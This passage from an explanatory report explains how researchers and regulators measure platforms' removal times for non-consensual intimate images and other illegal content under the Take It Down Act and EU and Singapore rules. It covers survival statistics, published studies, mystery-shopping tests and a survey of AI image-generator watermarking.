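The measured time also depends on what counts as removal. The platform may delete the image for everyone or block it in a single country. A search engine may delist the page, which removes the link from its results but leaves the page up for anyone who has the address. Harlan, Jo and Crockett (2026) reviewed the reporting systems of seven large services in *Mapping the Burden* and criticised the practice of hiding content only from the person who reported it. This can easily mislead an investigator who checks from the reporting account, because the image is still visible from every other account.

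Suppose someone posts a fake nude of a woman at noon on 1 June. She uses the platform's ordinary report button at noon on 11 June. At noon on 14 June she finds the right form and sends a valid request. Google delists the page at noon on 15 June, the platform blocks the image in her country twelve hours later, and it deletes the image for everyone at noon on 18 June.

| Days from | Delisted from search | Blocked in her country | Deleted for everyone |
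| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Posting | 14 | 14.5 | 17 |
| First report | 4 | 4.5 | 7 |
| Valid request | 1 | 1.5 | 4 |

All nine figures are true, but under the Act the relevant figure is the four days at the bottom right, so the platform missed its deadline. Section 3 requires platforms to remove the image and does not mention blocking it by country, so an auditor who accepts the 1.5 days is interpreting the law in the platform's favour.

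The three days between the woman's first report and her valid request don't count against the platform, even if its menus caused the delay. Harlan and her co-authors found the reporting systems onerous and unclear, and a badly designed form can keep the legal clock from starting. The time between first report and valid request is therefore worth publishing as a separate figure. When a platform finds an image itself, there is no complaint to count from, so removal time can only be measured from posting.

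### Recording removals from outside

An investigator needs cases with a known start. They can come from victims who kept a copy of their request, from a helpline, or from an archive of removal notices. People who turn to a helpline have often already failed to get an answer, so their cases will probably look slower than average. The procedure is then simple:

1. Write down the times of posting, first report and valid request, with the time zone.
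2. Open the page on a fixed schedule, for example every hour for three days and once a day after that.
3. Check from an account that did not send the report, from a second country, and in a search engine.
4. Note how the image went: a removal notice from the platform, a deletion by the uploader, or a closed account.
5. Stop on a date chosen in advance, and keep every case that is still online in the data.

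The schedule of checks matters because finding an image gone shows only that it was removed at some point since the previous check. If an investigator sees the image at hour 40 and finds it gone at hour 64, they cannot tell whether the platform met a 48-hour deadline. A single check at exactly hour 48 settles that question, and other checks are needed only to narrow down when the image was removed. Testing India's two-hour limit for acting on complaints about intimate images would require a check at exactly hour two, so daily checks could not test it.

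### Images still online when the study ends

Suppose an investigator follows ten valid removal requests, each about one image, for ten days each. The platform removes eight of the images, after 6, 12, 20, 30, 40, 47, 70 and 120 hours. The other two are still online on day ten.

The platform removed only six of the ten images within 48 hours, so its compliance rate is 60%. The average over the eight removals is misleading because it is 345 ÷ 8, or about 43 hours, which is under the 48-hour limit.

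The published average leaves out the two worst cases, images that were still up when the study ended. Nobody knows when they will come down, if ever, but each stayed up for at least 240 hours. Counting each as 240 hours gives an average of 82.5 hours across all ten images, so the true average is at least that, almost twice the published one.

Statisticians call such cases censored and usually handle them with survival analysis, which medical researchers use for patients who are still alive when a trial ends. Its main tool is the survival curve, which shows the share of patients still alive or, here, of images still online at each moment after the start. For the ten requests, the curve starts at 100% and drops ten points at each removal. It reaches 50% at hour 40, 40% at hour 48 and 20% at hour 120, then stays there until the study ends because two people's images are still online. The compliance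 rate is the share removed by hour 48, which is again 60%.

With equal follow-up, counting gives the same answer. The curve becomes necessary when the investigator has watched some cases for longer than others. Suppose that one of the two stubborn requests had gone in only 24 hours before the study ended. It was still online then, so it is neither a success nor a failure under a 48-hour rule. The standard method, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, uses the case for as long as the investigator watched it and then takes it out of the count:

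S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

S(t) is the share of images still online at time t. Each removal time up to t adds one factor, where d is the number of images that came down at that time and n is the number still online and under observation just before it.

The removals at 6, 12 and 20 hours give 9/10 × 8/9 × 7/8, which is 0.70. The short case leaves the count at hour 24, so six images remain under observation. The removals at 30, 40 and 47 hours give 5/6 × 4/5 × 3/4, which is 0.50. Multiplying the two gives 0.35, so an estimated 65% of images came down within 48 hours. Dropping the short case would give 67% (six of nine), and counting it as a failure would give 60%. The method in effect counts the short case as half a success, because half of the six comparable images came down between hour 24 and hour 48.

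This assumes that cases dropped from the count early would have followed the same pattern as the rest. That is reasonable when they were dropped because the study ended. It is weaker when the uploader deleted the image, since uploaders may be quickest to delete the images that draw the most complaints, which the platform would probably also have removed first. Ten requests are also far too few to judge a platform, since six successes out of ten give a 95% confidence interval of about 26% to 88%.

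### Delays in the EU's database

The EU's public database of moderation decisions holds far more removal times than any outsider could collect by hand. Like the 43-hour average, though, it leaves out content that no platform acted on. Truong and colleagues used the 2024 records that Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and Snapchat had marked as illegal content. They left out X and any records with impossible dates, as the previous section described, then calculated the time from posting to removal for each remaining item.

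They then drew a survival curve for each platform and fitted an exponential formula to it:

P(t) = e^(−t/τ)

P(t) is the share still online t days after posting, and τ (tau) is the expected delay, the average time to removal under the formula. The formula describes a platform that removes the same fraction of the remaining content every day. After τ days, 37% is still online, and half is gone after about 0.69 × τ days. The third column below shows this halfway time, calculated from the researchers' estimates of τ.

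| Platform | Expected delay (days) | Half gone after (days) | Effect on spread in the simulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TikTok | 6 | 4 | Some |
| Facebook | 31 | 21 | Some |
| Instagram | 87 | 60 | No significant effect |
| Snapchat | 136 | 94 | No significant effect |
| YouTube | 286 | 198 | No significant effect |

The formula fits short delays reasonably well but long ones badly, underestimating how much content stays up for a very long time. Truong and colleagues therefore call their estimates optimistic. The estimates are also optimistic because the database omits illegal content that no platform ever found.

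The ranking of the platforms is less reliable than it looks, because the gap between YouTube's 286 days and TikTok's 6 is largely a difference between old music and film clips on YouTube and other kinds of content on TikTok. In the researchers' breakdown by type of content, 375,531 of about 408,000 YouTube records (92%) concern copyright, with an expected delay of 276 days, while TikTok has no copyright records. The platforms' delays are close for hate speech, at 12 days for YouTube and 10 for TikTok, but far apart for child endangerment, at 88 days for YouTube and 1 for TikTok.

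The longest delay in the breakdown is 2,362 days, about six and a half years, for privacy violations on YouTube. The delay is counted from when a video was posted, so this doesn't necessarily mean that YouTube responds slowly to requests. If someone asked YouTube in 2024 to remove a video from 2017 and YouTube did so the same day, the database would show a delay of about seven years.

TikTok filed 12,271 records about non-consensual intimate images, with an expected delay of six days. That delay is the figure in the breakdown closest to the subject of the Take It Down Act, but it starts at posting, so it can't show whether a platform met a deadline that starts with a complaint.

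### How delay affects the number of people who see an image

Truong and colleagues also simulated how these delays affect the audience for illegal posts. In their model, accounts in a follower network post and reshare content, and on average 1% of posts are illegal. They removed illegal posts after an expected delay of between two hours and 739 days, depending on the setting. For each setting, they compared 70 runs with removals to 70 runs without. They tracked the prevalence of illegal content, its reach (how many accounts saw it) and its impressions (how many times accounts saw it).

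When the expected removal delay was below nine hours, prevalence, reach and impressions all fell by 95% to 100%. With an expected delay of one day, reach and impressions fell by only about 60%. The reduction in prevalence shrank more slowly and was negligible by the time the expected delay reached 46 days. The results barely changed when the researchers varied the share of illegal posts, how concentrated they were among a few accounts, or the shape of the network.

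If this is roughly right, a platform can meet the 48-hour rule every time and still remove many images after most of their audience has seen them, because the 48 hours begin only when the victim finds the image and complains. But the simulation gives illegal posts the same appeal as other posts, ignores recommendations from accounts that a user doesn't follow, and takes its activity levels from Twitter data. It also models only how posts spread through feeds. An intimate image on an obscure site that turns up whenever someone searches for the victim's name can harm her for years without spreading, so removing it after 46 days still matters a great deal to her.

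### Why platforms report response times under a day

Platforms themselves report much shorter times than these delays. In their 2024 transparency reports under the Digital Services Act, most platforms gave a median of less than 24 hours between receiving a notice and acting on it. In the 2022 national reports for Germany and Austria, they reported removing 80% of illegal content within 24 hours.

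Both sets of figures can be true. If someone posts an image on 1 March, a user reports it on 30 March and the platform removes it twelve hours later, the transparency report will show half a day and the database about 29 days. Truong and colleagues infer that long delays arise largely before anyone detects or flags the content. That is plausible, but the two sources don't cover the same items, and the medians in the transparency reports are not specific to illegal content. A median also doesn't show how slow the slower half is. A platform that answers 51 of every 100 notices within an hour and the other 49 after a month has a median response time of under an hour.

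Truong and colleagues recommend that the EU require platforms to record when they detected the content or received a notice about it, alongside the dates of posting and removal. Anyone could then split each delay into the time before the platform knew about the content and the time after, and draw a survival curve for the second part alone.

Critics object that short deadlines lead to hasty removals. Speed alone is not enough to judge a platform, because one that deleted every reported image without looking at it would score perfectly on latency. The Take It Down Act sets no penalty for bad-faith requests. Copyright law does, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes, but people still abuse its notices. Press Gazette's *US copyright law has been weaponised to silence reporting around the world* describes a critical article about a company that disappeared from Google's results after a false copyright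 claim and returned only days later. In 2020 France's Constitutional Council struck down a law on online hate, partly because its short deadline left platforms no time to wait for a judge. Truong and colleagues, whose simulation favours speed, suggest that platforms remove only obvious cases at once and reduce the visibility of the rest during review, but reducing visibility alone would not meet the American Act's deadline for a valid request. Alongside the compliance rate, an auditor can publish the share of removals that the platform later reversed. A later section covers the evidence on how much lawful content is removed.

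### What happened after 54,000 copyright notices

Before the Take It Down Act, one of the few legal tools American victims had was the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, which lets copyright owners demand that websites remove their work. Copyright normally belongs to whoever took the picture, so victims can use the DMCA to remove selfies but not pictures an abuser took. It is also a poor fit for AI-made fakes.

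Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Law of One's Own*, studied more than 54,000 DMCA notices about intimate images, which listed over 85 million links and spanned more than a decade. The notices came from Lumen, an archive of removal requests at Harvard University. According to the study's first draft, the removal times come from only 1,564 notices, which the researchers followed day by day in August and September 2024. Only 50 of these concerned private images shared without consent, and the rest came from performers and others protecting commercial material.

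A script requested each page once a day, for up to 50 links per notice. It counted a page as removed if the server returned an error or a redirect, or if the text contained words such as "not available". A second script checked whether the page was still in Google's index. Nobody had to store any images, which is an advantage in this field. The method can wrongly count a page as removed if the site blocks scripts with an error message.

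The researchers began with notices from the previous four weeks, so some links were already weeks old when monitoring started. The daily checks could not record removals that had happened before then, a problem called left truncation. Counting the surviving links from day zero would therefore overestimate how long hosts took to remove links. The Kaplan–Meier method corrects for this by counting each link only from the age it had when monitoring began. A link reported 21 days earlier counts toward the estimate for day 22 but not for day 2.

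The final version, published in 2025, gives these results for the private, non-commercial images:

| End point | Gone within 48 hours | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delisted from Google Search | More than half of links | Under 48 hours |
| Removed by the website's host | 5.39% of links | More than 45 days |

The study's first draft gave different headline figures, with hosts removing 4% of links within 48 hours and Google taking a median of 11.7 days to delist links. Those figures combined the private images with the much larger number of commercial ones, so anyone citing the study should use the final version.

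Google was at least nine times as likely as a host to act within 48 hours. Google says its staff check that a copyright notice is complete and free of other problems, then delist the link. Delisting helps the victim, since most people would find the page through a search, but the page itself typically stayed up for more than six weeks longer. A study of these images would therefore find that the system mostly works if it took delisting as its end point, and that it mostly fails if it took deletion.

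However, the 5.39% is not a compliance rate for the hosts. Most of these notices went to Google, and Li and colleagues had no record of whether the person had also written to the website. A host that never received a notice had no duty to act on it, so counting it understates compliance. But people typically write to the host first and turn to Google when that fails. In those cases the host's true delay was days or weeks longer than the study measured, which overstates compliance. The archive doesn't show which error is larger. The number of independent cases is also small. In the first draft, the 50 private notices listed 3,483 links, so one host deleting a whole gallery at once can visibly move the curve.

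Li and colleagues found that the sites people reported most often for private images were smaller websites. This is a problem for regulators because nearly all the transparency data and most of the audits cover large platforms. The type of complaint can matter as much as the site. *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (2024), an experiment by Li, Zhang and colleagues that the next section describes, found that X removed AI-made nudes much faster after copyright reports than after reports under its own nudity policy.

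### Removal times since May 2026

All of this evidence predates 19 May 2026, when the 48-hour duty took effect, and researchers and platforms have published little about removal times since then. Two pieces of work from 2026 are relevant but do not show how long removals take under the duty. For Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes*, journalists looked for reporting forms on 16 apps and platforms three times between 12 and 19 May, but they did not time any removals.

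The other is a study of Grok, the chatbot built into X. In *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) collected conversations from February and March 2026 in which Grok had made an image, and estimated that about 3% of them produced sexualised images of real people, probably without their consent. They did not measure how long these images stayed up. The only sign of removal in their data is that the images in 1,436 of 51,477 conversations (2.8%) no longer loaded by the time of analysis. Either X or the users may have deleted the images, and the conversations may not have involved abuse.

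The quickest way to get a before-and-after comparison would be to repeat the copyright study on notices sent since May, using the same archive and daily checks, with the original figures of 5.39% and 45 days as the baseline. Much faster removals would be the first sign that the new duty, or the threat of a fine, had changed what hosts do. The result would still not be a compliance rate, because a copyright notice to Google isn't a valid request to the host, and many of the small sites are probably outside the FTC's practical reach.

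## Sending test reports about planted content

A test report is a report that an investigator, posing as an ordinary user, sends about content they planted. Someone who times removals from outside usually has to guess when the victim's request arrived and whether it was complete. An investigator who posts the image and sends the request doesn't have to guess. Regulators often call this method mystery shopping, because shops check their staff in a similar way by paying people to pose as customers.

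The investigator first checks that the platform has a way to report content, then plants content that the platform would have a duty to remove and reports it as an ordinary user would. The investigator records every response and deletes whatever is still online at the end.

### Finding the reporting route

An investigator who finds no way to request removal on a covered platform has found a breach of the US Take It Down Act and does not need to send a test report. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, checked 16 services in the week before the duty to offer a removal process took effect. By 19 May 2026 its journalists had found some way to request removal on 15 of them. The exception was Apple's App Store, where users could report an app as pornographic but not for non-consensual images.

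On five of the 16 services, including Apple's, the journalists found no form that worked without logging in. A victim may need such a form because she may have no account on the site where someone posted her picture. Two of the five companies said they would open one on 19 May. Other reporting routes were hard to spot. Bluesky put deepfakes under "Adult content", TikTok had a web form but no matching option in the app's reporting menu, and Instagram linked to its form from a small note at the bottom of the screen.

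A yes-or-no check would miss all of this, so an investigator should also count the steps and note whether the form needs a login and whether a web search finds it. Most of that work requires no planted content. For *Available but Not Usable* (2026), researchers asked teenagers to report harmless posts on four platforms from research accounts. The teenagers had the most trouble before the form opened, because they couldn't tell which button led to it.

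### Planting, reporting and recording

The planted content must clearly trigger the duty. If a moderator could reasonably judge it lawful, a refusal to remove it proves little. For the 48-hour rule, the test needs an intimate image and a request with all four parts that the Act requires. The investigator should keep a dated copy of the request. A second account should send the request, because victims and abusers are different people. It helps to wait some days before reporting, to see whether the platform finds the image by itself.

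After that, the investigator checks the page just as when timing any other removal. The investigator should also log acknowledgements, requests for more information, refusals and suspensions, as well as any report the platform never answers.

Investigators should plan the clean-up before they post anything. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), researchers planted posts to see whether AI search engines would cite them. They logged each post's address and what happened to it, deleted the posts on their own accounts within four weeks of each phase, and later searched again to see whether the material still appeared. They had also paid a commercial service to publish some pages, which they could only ask to have deleted. Investigators should therefore plant intimate images only from accounts they control.

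### Fifty fake nudes on X

The best-known test of this kind is a 2024 experiment on X by Li and colleagues. They used an AI model to make five nude images, each of a different invented woman, and posted all five from each of ten new accounts, for a total of 50 posts. Every post carried the same three pornographic hashtags and no other text.

Ten to twelve days later, the researchers reported the 25 posts on five of the accounts through X's form for non-consensual nudity. A week after that, they reported the 25 posts on the other five accounts through X's copyright form. The reports came from five more accounts in the names of the invented women. They reported each post separately to make it more likely that different reviewers or software runs would handle the reports. They then watched the posts for 21 days.

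| | Copyright form | Nudity form |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Posts reported | 25 | 25 |
| Posts removed within 21 days | 25 | 0 |
| Time to removal | About 13 to 25 hours, 20.3 on average | None removed |
| Posting accounts suspended | 5 of 5, temporarily | 0 of 5 |
| Message to the posting accounts | Email with the copyright report | None |

Every account had the same five pictures, so X took down a woman's picture on copyright grounds from one account and left the identical picture up on another, where she had reported it as non-consensual. In earlier trials, reporting one copy never led X to remove a second. The Take It Down Act now requires X to look for identical copies as well when it receives a valid request.

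Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the law. Federal copyright law backs the copyright form, whereas in 2024 only X's own policy backed the nudity form, so they called for a federal law on intimate images. Congress passed one in 2025. The legal explanation is probably right, but the two groups of reports also differed in other ways. The nudity form required official ID, which invented women don't have, and the paper's main text does not explain how the researchers dealt with this. X may have discarded the reports for that reason, although it never replied to say so. X also allows consensual nudity, and the hashtags may have made the posts look like ordinary adult content. The copyright message was longer, because X had answered a short one in a trial by asking for more information.

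### How much none out of 25 proves

If X had been acting on one nudity report in ten, there would have been about a 7% chance that all 25 separate reports failed. Since none of the 25 led to a removal, we can be 95% confident that the true removal rate was below about 11%, by the same reasoning that gave 59 clean tests earlier.

This assumes that X made 25 separate decisions, but it may have made fewer. After the copyright reports, X removed all the images of any one woman within minutes of each other, so its staff or software apparently handled them as a batch. If X also handled the nudity reports in batches, the 25 results came from about five decisions, whether we group the images by the account that posted them or by the woman who reported them. No removals in five decisions would only show that the removal rate was below about 45%.

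Statisticians call this clustering, and a common rule of thumb covers the cases in between:

effective number of tests = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of images, m is the number in each group, and ρ (rho) measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical.

| ρ | Effective number of tests | Highest plausible removal rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 25 | 11% |
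| 0.5 | 8.3 | 30% |
| 1 | 5 | 45% |

Even 45% would be a dreadful removal rate, so the criticism of X holds in every row.

The gap between the two forms is also unlikely to be due to chance. If the form made no difference and five of the ten accounts were going to lose their images anyway, a random draw would have a 1 in 252 chance of putting exactly those five in the copyright group. But Li and colleagues don't describe a random draw, and they sent all the nudity reports within two days. A fault in X's nudity form that week could have stopped all 25 reports, and testing more images on the same days would not have revealed it.

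Clustering increases the number of tests needed. An investigator who needs 59 clean tests could plant one image on each of 59 accounts. With five images per account and a ρ of 0.5, the investigator would need 177 images to learn as much.

### How the experiment limited harm

Li and colleagues ran each face through facial-recognition software and several reverse-image searches, and used only faces that matched no real person. The researchers did nothing to attract viewers, and the posts averaged about eight views in three weeks. They chose X over Reddit partly because Reddit relies on volunteer moderators, who would have had to look at the pictures. Their 25 copyright reports added about 0.017% to X's yearly total.

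The university's ethics board classed the study as "not regulated" because it technically involved no human subjects. Li and colleagues took this as a sign that researchers can't leave the ethics to such boards. X's paid moderators may have had to view the images, and nobody asked for their consent. The software behind sexual deepfakes was often trained on pictures of people who never agreed to that use, so even a nude image of an invented person has some connection to real people.

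Some of the safeguards also made the test less realistic. Nobody knows whether X would have treated a picture with 100,000 views the same way, and planting one to find out would be unethical.

### What the experiment can't show about X today

Since May 2026, X has had a federal duty under the Take It Down Act, and according to Indicator, its app now has an option to report content under the Act. The 2024 experiment used an older privacy form. Although X ignored its own policy in 2024, it may well take the threat of a federal fine more seriously. The experiment is a baseline for measuring any change, but it predates the duty and so isn't evidence that X breaks the Act.

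It is still the main evidence people cite. In November 2026, Fontana and colleagues referred to it when they wrote that reporting content on X can be highly ineffective.

### Reporting real posts in the EU

Officials have mostly avoided planting content. In 2016 the European Commission and several large platforms agreed on a code of conduct on illegal hate speech, in which the platforms promised to review most reports within 24 hours. To test this, non-profit groups and a few public bodies spend about six weeks finding real posts they consider illegal and reporting them. *The role of civil society organisations in co-regulating online hate speech* describes how they first report as regular users and, if the company ignores them, report again through a channel reserved for trusted flaggers.

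In the seventh round, in spring 2022, 36 organisations sent 3,634 reports. According to the European Commission's *Countering illegal hate speech online* (2022), the companies assessed 64.4% of the reports within a day and removed 63.6% of the reported posts. The removal rate was 25.4 percentage points higher for trusted reports than for ordinary ones, up from a gap of 13.5 points in 2021. The Commission suggested that companies were increasingly treating the two kinds of report differently.

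The channels' removal rates aren't directly comparable, because groups often used the trusted channel to resend posts that a company had already left up. These posts were harder cases, which would lower the trusted channel's removal rate, but they were also getting a second look, which would raise it. Sending each post through a randomly chosen channel would have separated the effect of the reporter's status from these two effects.

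The latest round ran from 3 November to 12 December 2025, under a revised code that is now part of the Digital Services Act system. INACH, the network of anti-hate organisations that coordinated the round, reports results in the opposite direction for Meta's two platforms in its *Monitoring Report 2026* (2026). The last column comes from INACH's *2024 Monitoring Report*.

| Platform | Removed after ordinary reports, 2025 | Removed after trusted reports, 2025 | Removed after trusted reports, 2024 |
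| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TikTok | 62% | 67% | 48% |
| Facebook | 60% | 35% | 72% |
| X | 53% | 53% | 42% |
| Instagram | 39% | 17% | 68% |
| YouTube | 27% | No figure | 16% |

A 51-point fall on Instagram in a year looks more like a change in which posts the groups sent through which channel than a sign that Meta started to treat trusted reports worse, though that is possible. INACH notes that the groups mixed ordinary reports, reports through the button for illegal content, and trusted reports. It also describes removal rates as higher than the year before, which doesn't fit its own figures for trusted reports to Meta. One Slovak member, digiQ, whose data INACH's totals leave out, found the usual pattern. According to INACH's summary, *digiQ's 2025 Annual Hate Speech Monitoring report*, platforms removed over 85% of what digiQ reported through expert channels, while Facebook took a median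 of 41 days to assess ordinary reports.

The European Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026) calls the exercise a "mystery shopping" stress test and concludes that the platforms kept their promise to review most reports within 24 hours. But every platform that received reports, except X, disputed a significant share of the cases or classed them as errors, often because the groups had used the wrong channel. INACH's figures for YouTube also look far worse than the Commission's conclusion. YouTube assessed only 20% of reports within a day and gave no sign of having assessed 74%, so reporters couldn't tell whether anyone had looked at those.

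Planted content avoids most of these arguments, because the investigator knows what the post is and which channel the report went through. Real posts, however, cause no new harm, and they come from the accounts, languages and networks that moderators face.

### Singapore's regulator as a mystery shopper

Singapore's media regulator, IMDA, runs such tests itself. Its staff report real posts that break a platform's own rules, and in the first round they posed as members of the public, according to Singapore Law Watch's *More than half of reports of harm not dealt with*. IMDA's *Online Safety Assessment Report 2025* gives these results:

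| Service | Acted on, 2024 | Acted on, 2025 | Average time, 2024 | Average time, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HardwareZone (a local forum) | 89% | 93% | 3 days | 2 days |
| Facebook | 53% | 81% | 9 days | 4 days |
| X | 54% | 74% | 10 days | 5 days |
| YouTube | 46% | 68% | 5 days | 4 days |
| Instagram | 2% | 54% | 7 days | 4 days |
| TikTok | 39% | 25% | 5 days | 4 days |

After recording the outcome, IMDA openly flagged the posts that were still up, a step the EU rounds lack. The companies then acted on those posts for breaking company rules. This largely confirms that the original reports were justified, though a company may give way to its regulator on a borderline post.

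TikTok objected that the tests were a small snapshot compared with the nearly one million reports it evaluated from Singapore in the period. But a few hundred well-chosen cases can represent a million. TikTok found a violation in 36,602 of 954,289 reports, but that figure includes TikTok's mistakes and can't show how common they were, which is what IMDA was measuring. When users reported some terrorism videos, TikTok replied within 30 minutes that the videos broke no rules, then removed them after IMDA stepped in.

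TikTok also reported a median removal time of 22.5 hours, while IMDA measured an average of four days. Part of the gap may come from comparing a median with an average.

### Choices in the design

Random assignment is the easiest improvement to the X experiment. With ten accounts and two forms, the investigator randomly assigns five accounts to each form and sends both sets of reports on the same days. Chance then determines how differences in account age, timing or the platform's workload are distributed between the two groups.

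A test also needs lawful posts that look similar to the planted ones. Suppose an investigator reports 60 planted nudes and 60 matching pictures of people in swimwear, which the Act doesn't cover. Platform C removes 57 of the nudes and 54 of the swimwear pictures, while Platform D removes 57 nudes and 3 swimwear pictures. Both removed 95% of what they had to remove, but Platform C apparently deletes nearly everything reported to it. Reporting lawful pictures as abuse uses up moderators' time, so investigators should report no more of them than the comparison needs.

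New accounts are convenient but may distort the result. Li and colleagues used accounts with no photo or biography, which look like spam accounts. X told IMDA that in one category, about 96% of 3.1 million reports from Singapore came from accounts it later suspended for spam or other violations. A platform with that problem has good reason to give less weight to reports from empty new accounts, so a test that relies on them may make the platform look slower than it is for established users. Testing with both new accounts and accounts created months earlier would show how much this matters.

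The language and country of the report also matter. In the 2025 EU round, platforms took down nothing in Maltese, even when the reporters supplied translations. Groups in Spain, Portugal and the Netherlands found posts that X had blocked in their country but left visible elsewhere. A test that uses only English and one location would miss both.

One round of testing is not enough because results can change greatly between rounds. Instagram's rose from 2% to 54% in Singapore. Such changes can be interpreted only if the method stays the same. The press site Electron Libre's *Online hate moderation* put overall removal in the 2025 EU round at 60.6% and called it a slight decline from 2022. The European Commission warns against this comparison because its method had changed significantly. Firms may also learn to recognise testers between rounds, which a later section covers.

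### Requests that may not count

The Take It Down Act protects identifiable people. An invented woman is not an identifiable person and can't sign a removal request, so a platform that ignored a test report filed in her name has probably not broken Section 3.

Using a real volunteer seems to solve this, but someone who agreed to the posting can't honestly make the good-faith statement that a valid request needs.

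Platforms rarely know that the person in a test is invented, so the test is good evidence of how they treat requests that look valid. It is weak evidence of a violation in court, though. To get cases that count legally, an investigator could work with a helpline and follow the requests of real victims who agree to share them. Those cases can't be randomised and may be slower than average, but they don't require planted content or invented people.

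### Content that nobody may plant

Some material is off limits whatever the purpose. AI-made sexual images of children are illegal to make or possess in many countries, and researchers generally have no exemption. Planting an intimate deepfake of a real person who hasn't agreed would itself be the abuse the law is meant to stop.

Instead of planting content, investigators can search for what is already online. IMDA found 73 cases of child sexual abuse material on X this way in 2025, up from 33, and X removed all of them only after IMDA flagged them. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known for sexual deepfakes and similar material, without interacting with anyone or downloading anything. They found 50 members depicted in or associated with such material, eight of them in manipulated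 sexual images that were still online. A search without reports can't measure how a platform responds to them.

Platforms' terms usually forbid fake accounts, and a company can close the accounts in the middle of a study or sue the researchers. Li and colleagues accepted that ethical testing sometimes means breaking a platform's rules. They cited *Sandvig v. Barr*, in which academics wanted to test hiring websites for discrimination using invented profiles. In 2020 a US federal court found that breaking a website's terms in this way was not a crime under the main anti-hacking law. The ruling doesn't protect researchers elsewhere, and it doesn't protect them from a claim for breach of contract.

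Testers who send copyright reports also risk a penalty for false claims. American law generally gives no copyright to images made entirely by AI, so the 25 claims that led X to remove images may have had no legal basis.

### Whether regulators run such tests

IMDA sends test reports, and the Commission does so through its partner groups, but both report real posts rather than planted ones. In the United States, the FTC relies mainly on victims' complaints. Its template for warning letters to "nudify" companies cites only "information Commission staff has reviewed". The FTC may be sending test requests without announcing it, as it has used the method in other fields. For example, it has sent investigators to funeral homes as customers to check whether they hand over the required price lists.

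As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a planted-content test of removals under the Take It Down Act. The closest test published since May concerns app stores. For the Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026), investigators set up four accounts for a fictional 13-year-old boy. Together, the accounts had access to 135 nudify apps, although Apple and Google both ban such apps. The companies removed some of the apps from their stores, but these kept working on the test phones.

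Repeating the X experiment would need few changes to fill the gap: the new Take It Down option instead of the old privacy form, random assignment, one image per account and a check at hour 48. If 59 accounts produced no failures, the test would show that X removes at least 95% of such images in time. If X ignored the reports as it did in 2024, a handful of accounts would show a serious problem, and the FTC could then demand X's log of real requests.

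## Testing what AI generators produce

An investigator can test a provider's compliance by using its product. Providers must mark what their systems produce and keep those systems from producing some material, mainly sexual images of children and of people who haven't consented. Tests of marking are cheap and legal, but many depend on detection software that the providers own. Tests for barred content are much harder to run, because making some of it is a crime even for a tester.

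### How to run a marking test

The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose the tools the way a user would find them, for example from the top results in a search engine and an app store, and fix the number in advance.
2. Write one set of requests and give it to every tool. Cover each type of output the tool offers: images, video, audio and text.
3. Save every file with the tool's own download button. Note the date, the version, the type of account and when the tool came on the market.
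4. Check the untouched files for each kind of mark.
5. Make altered copies and check them again.
6. Run ordinary photographs, recordings and human-written text through the same checks.

The requests in step 2 need variety, because some content is hard to watermark. *SynthID-Image* (2025), Google's paper on its image watermark, lists black-and-white pictures, logos, pixel art and sparse drawings as difficult cases. It also says that leaving certain content unmarked can make the marks on the rest more robust. An investigator who asks only for colour photographs would miss such gaps.

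Lawyers and engineers call a machine-readable sign that AI made a file a provenance signal. There are four common kinds:

| Provenance signal | Where it is | Who can read it | What often destroys it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain metadata | Text fields in the file | Anyone with free software | Any program that rewrites the file |
| Signed credentials | Metadata with a cryptographic signature | Anyone, with an open checking tool | Re-encoding, resizing, screenshots |
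| Watermark in images, audio or video | The pixels or the sound | Whoever has the matching detector | Heavy cropping, strong compression, filters |
| Watermark in text | The choice of words | Whoever has the secret key | Paraphrase, translation |

The main format for signed credentials is C2PA, an industry standard that companies also call Content Credentials. For step 5, the investigator can recompress, crop, rotate and rescale the files, take screenshots, and play audio aloud and re-record it. Uploading a file to a social network also alters it, as the next section explains.

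### A survey of 50 image generators

The most useful model for such a test is a study that predates the EU's marking duty. In *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) examined 50 image generators. They made at least two images with each, one harmless and one an obvious deepfake. They inspected the metadata, ran the images through every relevant detector they could find, and read each tool's documentation and any public code.

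| Group | Tools | Tools with a machine-readable mark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Companies using their own model | 10 | 8 |
| Other tools from Google Search and Apple's App Store | 30 | 9 |
| Models and apps on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models | 10 | 2 |
| **All** | **50** | **19 (38%)** |

The 38% counts 19 tools, but five of them marked only some of their images. If every image has to carry a mark, the figure falls to 14 of 50, or 28%. Twelve tools used metadata, which anyone can remove, and only eight used an invisible watermark.

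Small apps often run on a large company's model, but their output did not reliably carry that company's marks. Many tools built on models from Stability AI and Black Forest Labs showed no sign of the watermark those developers use. A sample of only famous products would have missed this and put the rate at 80%.

The survey could also have missed marks. Rijsbosch and colleagues found undisclosed watermarks in six tools only because the code for reading them was public. Meta said it used an invisible watermark, but it had not released a detector. "No mark found" therefore means that no available detector found one.

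Visible labels were rarer still. Nine tools added one, and five of those let users avoid it by ticking a box or paying.

None of these companies had to mark anything in early 2025. Since 2 December 2026 the EU duty has covered older systems too, so repeating the survey on the same 50 tools would show how much the law has changed their marking. Some large companies may still leave some content unmarked. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports that Meta did not seem to add Content Credentials to images and videos from meta.ai, although Meta helps run the group behind the standard.

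### Detection rates and false alarms

A watermark detector scores each file and reports a mark if the score passes a threshold. With a lower threshold, it recognises more marked files but also wrongly flags more unmarked ones. The detection rate (the share of marked files recognised) therefore means little without the false-positive rate (the share of unmarked files wrongly flagged). Testers usually set the false-positive rate first and then measure the detection rate.

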